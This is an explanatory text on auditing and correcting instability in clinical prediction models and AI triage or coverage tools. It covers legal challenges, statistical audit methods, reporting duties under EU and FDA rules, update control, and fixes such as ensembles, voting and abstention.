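| Dispute | Who could examine the algorithm | What challengers had to show | Time taken | Effect on other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coverage appeal | Usually only the insurer and its supplier | That the patient qualifies for the care | Days to months, longer in court | None directly |
| Lokken | Plaintiffs get documents about it, but not its data, rules or code | That UnitedHealth broke its promise of review by staff and physicians | Nearly three years without a decision on the merits | Possible if the court allows a class action |
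| Cigna | The parties, through the lawsuit | That doctors gave no proper review | More than three years so far | Up to 3 million members if the court agrees |
| WISeR records | CMS and its contractors | That the public was entitled to the records | About six months from lawsuit to the first large release | Public scrutiny, but no new decisions on care |
| Arkansas | The patients' lawyer, through the lawsuit | That the state gave inadequate notice | About 16 months | The old rule fell for everyone |
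| UK livers | Outside researchers, from published details | No legal test; they showed implausible results | Five years from launch to the *Lancet* article | Continued review |

Access to the algorithm mattered less than one might expect. The Arkansas patients won the quickest general remedy by challenging how the state had introduced its algorithm. The UK researchers could study the liver formula closely but had no legal way to force a change. An ordinary appeal is still the best route for a single patient who needs care this week.

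Outside Arkansas, none of these challenges has shown that a patient received different recommendations without a relevant clinical change. In the liver scheme, a repeated blood test might reverse the order of two closely ranked patients, but the published criticism concerned errors and priorities that repeating the test would not fix. In the American coverage disputes, a reversal on appeal means that a later review, often with new documents, changed the first decision. It doesn't show what the software would have recommended if run twice.

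## Auditing for instability and correcting the system

An audit for instability reruns the insurer's software to find out how easily it could have recommended something else. A coverage appeal can succeed without this step.

### Auditing one complaint

Suppose the man with the swollen calf complains that the model advised him to rest at home. If the decision record is complete and the model version still exists, an auditor can proceed as follows:

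1. Run the model on the stored input a fixed number of times, at the original settings, and count how often the advice differs from the advice he received.
2. Do the same with altered versions of the input, using only changes that clinicians listed beforehand as medically irrelevant, such as corrected spelling.
3. If the developer can rebuild the model, run the rebuilt versions on the stored input too.

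The auditor should leave the original reply out of the count. The man complained because of that reply, so including it would make such replies look more common than they are.

A run of identical answers proves less than it seems to. If a model gives different advice with probability p, the chance of seeing no flip in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest flip rate that the result leaves plausible:

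p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a flip | Highest plausible flip rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Twenty identical answers therefore can't rule out that about one run in seven would have gone the other way. The range is wider when some runs differ. Four of the ten further runs in the man's record recommended seeing a clinician, which is consistent with a true rate from 12% to 74%. If 40 of 100 runs did so, the range would be about 30% to 50%.

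Testing an altered input takes more runs, because the auditor has to compare two rates. Suppose the model recommends a visit in 40% of runs on the misspelt message and 20% on the corrected one. With sixty runs of each, the auditor would detect the difference about 70% of the time. If the rates were 40% and 30%, the auditor would miss the difference about four times in five. Clinicians should choose the list of changes before testing begins, because an auditor who tries ten harmless changes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

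Rerunning a fixed equation on the same inputs gives the same result, so for the man with a risk of 9.8% the auditor would go straight to the rebuilt models. Of the 200 rebuilt models, 84 recommended the drug, which suggests that roughly 35% to 49% of all such models would.

A model can also pass every repeat test in a case where doctors disagree. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) put each of its cases to 12 models ten times. For 11 of them, all ten decisions in a typical case were the same, but physicians disagreed about as much as a panel split 72 to 28. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that consistency and accuracy were independent in clinical question answering. The auditor should therefore also ask several clinicians what they would have advised.

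### Auditing a whole system

A system audit applies the same tests to a random sample of past cases. A single average would hide the difference between patients near the decision threshold and the rest. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 patients are close to the threshold and that 40% of them get a different recommendation from a rebuilt model, compared with 0.5% of the others. The overall flip rate is 2.5%, which describes neither group. The 48 or so flips far from the threshold may also do more harm in total than the 200 near it, because each mistake there is more serious.

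Miller and Blume propose a checklist for such an audit. The auditor checks how widely each patient's estimate varies, how often recommendations flip, whether particular groups or risk levels are worse affected, and which modelling choices cause the problem. The checklist covers only rebuilt models, so a hospital using a language model would also need to test repeat runs and altered messages.

Some software ranks patients for a limited service instead of applying a fixed threshold. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) examined this kind of system in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, using the records of about 1.6 million Stanford patients. They trained the same neural network ten times with different random seeds to predict emergency admissions, then compared the lists of patients whom a care manager would contact first. They measured overlap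 with the Jaccard index, which is the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 30 share 24 patients, the index is 24/36, or 0.67. Short lists overlapped less than long ones, so the seed has the most effect on who is selected when the service has few places.

The seed also affected who was on the list. Among the 30 patients at highest risk, the proportion of women varied by about 10 percentage points, or three patients, between networks. A hospital that checked one network for balance between the sexes could have reached a different conclusion about another.

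An auditor should compare women and men at similar levels of risk, because higher risk estimates tend to vary more. Riley and Collins built a model from 752 heart-attack patients and found that rebuilding it moved women's estimates by an average of 2.7 points and men's by 1.7. They saw no immediate cause for concern, partly because the women had somewhat higher estimated risks. Small groups are also hard to compare, because an audit needs about 550 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flip rates of 4% and 8%.

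The best available way to judge a model's changed answers to altered messages is to check whether doctors change their answers too, as in the benchmark by Gourabathina and colleagues. Two panels of doctors may differ by chance, so an auditor should also send some unaltered cases to a second panel. Like the benchmark, an audit should report harmful recommendations separately from unnecessary care, because ten recommendations that change to an unneeded blood test are less alarming than ten that change away from the emergency department.

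### Who runs the audit, and when to suspend the system

A hospital can rerun stored cases itself if the supplier lets it send them in bulk. Usually only the supplier can rebuild the model, but it has a commercial interest in a low flip rate. It would be sensible for the hospital to choose the cases, the variations and the pass mark, the supplier to rebuild the models, and an independent auditor to check the results.

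The auditor must test the version and settings used in patient care. A supplier that provided a test copy set to a temperature of zero would make its system look more stable than it is. The hospital should also keep its test cases private so that nobody can tune the model to them.

The main laws and guides set no maximum flip rate, so the hospital has to choose its own limits before it sees the results. Reasonable grounds for suspending a use of the software would be:

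- repeated flips away from urgent care in cases where clinicians agree that the patient needs it
- a flip rate whose upper bound, not just its estimate, exceeds the hospital's limit
- a clear disadvantage for one group at the same level of risk
- a change of model that the supplier did not disclose and the hospital has not tested.

Suspending the software also carries risks. If nurses miss more clots without it than with it, the hospital may do better to keep it running and have a nurse check every recommendation to stay at home.

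Hospitals can withdraw a model without waiting for a regulator. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the software was raising spurious alarms. Instability was not the cause. The San Diego trial of MedLog did measure instability, by checking repeated answers during real work, but that work was quality reporting, not treatment. The Stanford comparison was research on old records. It is unclear how many hospitals or regulators routinely run such audits.

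### Complaints, overrides and incident reports

Auditors can use complaints to decide where to look, but complaints are a poor measure of how common a problem is. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recommendations are arbitrary, and patients complain about 20 of those and 20 of the other 9,800. Half the complaints would then concern arbitrary recommendations, although only 2% of all recommendations are arbitrary.

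Complaints also over-represent cases in which the software recommended too little care. A patient wrongly sent home may return seriously ill and complain, whereas one who has an unnecessary scan may be grateful for it. A developer who adjusted a model only in response to complaints would gradually make it recommend too much care. Overrides have a different bias. They depend on a clinician noticing something wrong, so they are likely to be rarest in the busiest departments, where bad advice is most likely to go unnoticed.

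Auditors should review a random sample of cases as well as the complaints and overrides, and report the results separately, because complaints can't establish how rare dangerous flips are, however many are collected. If a random sample of 300 cases contains no dangerous flips, the true rate is probably below 1%.

If the software is a medical device, its manufacturer must also report some flips as incidents. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, manufacturers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, including malfunctions that might have led to death or serious harm but did not. They must also report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents. American manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again.

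American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. If a nurse overrides the advice about a swollen calf and the patient comes to no harm, her hospital has no duty to tell anyone, and the manufacturer may never learn of the problem. A voluntary report would be most useful if it gave the number of runs and how many differed. If the hospital reports only that the software gave wrong advice, the manufacturer might rerun the message once, get the right advice and close the file.

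### Repeating the audit after an update

An audit result applies only to the version tested. In the United States, a manufacturer often has to make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing a device. A predetermined change control plan lets it update AI software without a new submission for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan should describe the intended changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced a version from December 2024.

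A plan that tests only overall accuracy could let through an update that changes many patients' recommendations. If the old and new versions each classify 900 of 1,000 test patients correctly but make entirely different mistakes, 200 patients get a different recommendation.

Some of the recommendations that change after an update are improvements, so a manufacturer shouldn't aim for zero changes. It can judge how many changes are due to chance by rebuilding the old version with a new random seed. If the rebuild changes 150 recommendations and the update changes 160, the new data probably account for few of the update's changes. The manufacturer could then write a limit into its plan, for example on the number of patients whom the old version classified correctly and the new one does not.

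A supplier may update its language model without telling the hospitals that use it. A hospital can check for changes by running the same 50 test cases every week, 20 times each, and looking for a shift in the answers.

### What each correction can remove

| Correction | Instability it reduces | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging models built with different seeds | Variation from the seed | Error from the shared data | Training and running several models |
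| Majority vote over runs | Run-to-run variation | Effects of wording, and errors the model usually makes | Computing in proportion to the runs |
| Abstention | Contradictory recommendations | Mistakes on which the models agree | Staff time |
| Simpler model | Variation between rebuilt models | Differences between measurements | Sometimes accuracy |
| More data | Variation from the choice of patients | Run-to-run variation and differences in the input | Collecting the data |
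| Standardised inputs | Input instability | Variation between rebuilt models | Staff time and lost detail |

### Averaging several models

If a developer trains M networks on the same patients with different seeds and averages their estimates, the variance of the result is

σ²(data) + σ²(seed)/M

where σ(data) is the typical error from the choice of patients and σ(seed) is the typical error from the seed. Suppose these are 4 and 3 percentage points. One network then has a typical error of 5 points, an average of ten has 4.1, and even an average of a thousand has 4.0. The models all learned from the same patients, so averaging can't remove what those patients got wrong.

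Lopez-Martinez and colleagues tested ensembling on emergency admissions by building ten ensembles, each the average of ten networks. Two single networks put about 3.4% of all pairs of patients in opposite orders, judging by the reported rank correlation of 0.931. For two ensembles the figure was about 1.0%, lower than the 1.8% for logistic regression, and the AUC stayed at 0.911. The variation in the proportion of women among the 30 highest-ranked patients fell by half. The experiment required 100 networks, so the researchers ran it for only one of their four prediction tasks. A hospital using one ensemble would have to store and run ten networks.

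A single model can imitate an ensemble. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then train one further network to minimise

L + (λ/N) Σ_i (1/M) Σ_m |log f_m(x_i) − log f(x_i)|

L is the usual penalty for fitting the data badly, f(x_i) is the new network's estimate for patient i, and f_m(x_i) is the estimate from one of M bootstrap networks. N is the number of patients, and λ sets how strongly the second term pulls the new network towards the bootstrap networks. On the GUSTO-I heart-attack data, the average distance from the bootstrap networks' median estimate fell from 5.9 points to 1.9, with little change in the AUC. In the Framingham heart study, the distance fell from 8.8 points to 5.7.

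These gains probably overstate the benefit. The method trains the network to agree with the bootstrap networks and then scores it on that agreement, which doesn't show how much its estimates would change with new patients. The ordinary network in the GUSTO-I comparison also looks unusual. Its estimates differed significantly from the bootstrap median for 87% of patients, whereas chance alone should produce about 5%. In the simulated data, the figure was 6% and the distance fell by less, from 4.8 points to 3.4.

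Matijevic and Yau prefer a single network because the members of an ensemble use the inputs differently. In the Framingham data, the two blood-pressure readings were the most important inputs for one member but ranked near the bottom for others. The explanation of a patient's score would therefore depend on which member was used. However, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, found that explanations averaged over an ensemble were more consistent than those of single networks. The patient needs an explanation of the combined score, so disagreement among members is a weaker objection to ensembles than it first appears.

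### Voting over repeated runs

Software can sort a language model's replies into categories and take a majority vote, since it can't average them like risk estimates. If a model recommends referral in 30% of runs, a majority vote over five runs recommends it 16% of the time, and the chance that two results contradict each other falls from 42% to 27%. With 15 runs per vote, that chance falls to about 10%. If the model recommends referral in exactly half of its runs, voting doesn't reduce contradictions.

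Voting makes the model's usual answer more common, whether or not that answer is right. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested three-way votes on legal documents. When each of four models received the same request each time, voting changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points, because a vote can overrule a lone correct answer as easily as a lone mistake.

Voting also does not remove sensitivity to wording. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of software agents that receive instructions in several languages, found that a five-way vote increased a model's agreement with itself within one language more than its agreement across languages. Voting can also magnify the effect of wording. If a model recommends a visit in 70% of runs on a correctly spelt message and 30% on a misspelt one, five-run majority votes recommend a visit 84% and 16% of the time, which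 widens the gap from 40 points to about 67.

*Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that assigns billing codes to medical visits by voting over several simultaneous runs. Running them simultaneously avoids delay, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of runs. The system breaks ties by sorting the results and taking the lowest of the tied values. That may be harmless in billing, but a triage system that used the same rule and listed "stay at home" first would send the patient home whenever that option was among those tied. In triage, a person should resolve ties.

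### Abstaining when models disagree

In Black and colleagues' method, several models vote on a case. The ensemble gives the majority's answer if a statistical test shows that so large a majority would be unlikely if each vote were a coin toss, and otherwise abstains. At the usual 5% level, at least nine of ten models must agree, or 15 of 20. Five models are too few, because five tossed coins all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

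In tests with different seeds, no two ensembles of ten networks gave opposite answers for the same case, not counting cases where one answered and another abstained. The ensembles abstained on 3% to 6% of cases in six of the seven datasets, and on 29% in the smallest. In the dataset on doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, at least two of 24 single networks disagreed about 9.8% of patients, while the ensembles abstained on 5.0% and never contradicted each other. But only about 69% of the ensembles' recommendations were correct, barely more than without abstention. When a recommended dose was wrong, every ensemble that answered had recommended it.

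Adding models makes this kind of ensemble abstain less, even if the disagreement stays the same. An ensemble of ten of the rebuilt equations would nearly always abstain on the man with a risk of 9.8%. With all 200, the test would find a statistically significant majority and the ensemble would recommend no drug, although 42% of its members disagreed. The test doesn't establish whether a majority is large enough to rely on, so a hospital that wants a person to look at divided cases should set a minimum share of the vote, such as 80%.

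It should also consider how far the estimates spread. Most of the man's estimates lie between 8.1% and 11.9%. Even if his true risk is 11.9%, the loss from withholding the drug is only 0.19H, where H is the harm of treating someone who would never have had the event. For a patient whose estimates run from 3% to 40%, the loss could reach 3H. Staff time is limited, so that patient should come first. If a hospital assesses 400 patients a day and the software abstains on 5% of them, the 20 cases take more than two and a half hours at eight minutes each.

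### Simpler models, more data and standard inputs

A simpler model has fewer quantities to estimate, so changing the patients used to build it affects it less. Riley and Collins built lasso regressions from 752 patients. With seven relevant predictors, rebuilding the model changed a patient's estimate by an average of 1.9 points. When they added 20 irrelevant predictors, the average rose to 2.9, even though the lasso is supposed to discard such predictors. Clinicians can therefore make a model more stable by excluding implausible predictors before anyone looks at the data.

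Miller and Blume suggest that a constrained model may suit routine screening, while a flexible one may be worth its instability for cases that are hard to tell apart. The choice can be unclear, as it was with the Stanford models for diabetes admissions. Two neural networks ranked about 21% of patient pairs in opposite orders, compared with 5% for two logistic regressions. The network had the better AUC, 0.892 against 0.827, but the regression did better on a measure the researchers consider more informative for rare events.

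More data would help that network only if it included more admissions. The developers had about five million monthly predictions to learn from, but an admission followed only 701 of them. Halving this kind of instability takes roughly four times the data, so a single hospital may never collect enough and may have to pool records with others.

Standardizing inputs addresses a different cause of instability, which is variation in the inputs themselves. Averaging two blood-pressure readings cuts the random error by about 30% and takes a few extra minutes. A clinic can also specify the camera, lighting and angle for photographs, or replace a free-text box with fixed questions such as "Is one leg swollen, or both?" But a form can leave out an important detail, and using a language model to tidy patients' messages would add another unstable step, so the clinic should keep the original message and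 let the nurse read it.

### Looking again at similar patients

Correcting the system protects future patients but does nothing for those who have already received an arbitrary recommendation and didn't complain. They have as strong a claim to a second look as the patient who complained, because the only difference is that they didn't notice the problem. Hospitals already accept this reasoning when they find that a radiologist has misread scans and recheck that radiologist's other patients. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall a device that doesn't comply, but this doesn't in itself oblige a hospital to re-examine anyone.

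The audit's findings determine which patients count as similar. If the cause was an outdated smoking entry, the hospital should search for everyone who has an old entry and whose recommendation would change if they now smoked. If the model's advice varied between runs, the hospital should find patients who sent similar messages to the same version and were told to stay at home. If rebuilt models disagreed, it should look for other patients on whom they disagree. Each search relies on the decision records, so a hospital that stored only the final advice would have to contact many more people.

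Suppose the advice line received 300 messages about a swollen calf in the past year, and the model advised 180 of the patients to stay at home. Nurses overrode the advice for 120, leaving 60 without an appointment. The hospital should first call those who wrote in the past few weeks, since a clot may still be treatable, and then check the others' records for later clots. Patients close to a suitable threshold, such as the man with a risk of 9.8%, can wait for their next appointment, because the expected harm is small and an urgent call might cause more worry than it prevents.

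The search should include people who received treatment as well as people who didn't. A patient who takes a drug because one version of an equation put her just above the threshold is unlikely to complain, but she too may want to reconsider. The hospital should have a clinician reassess these cases from the facts, because rerunning the same model could replace one arbitrary recommendation with another.
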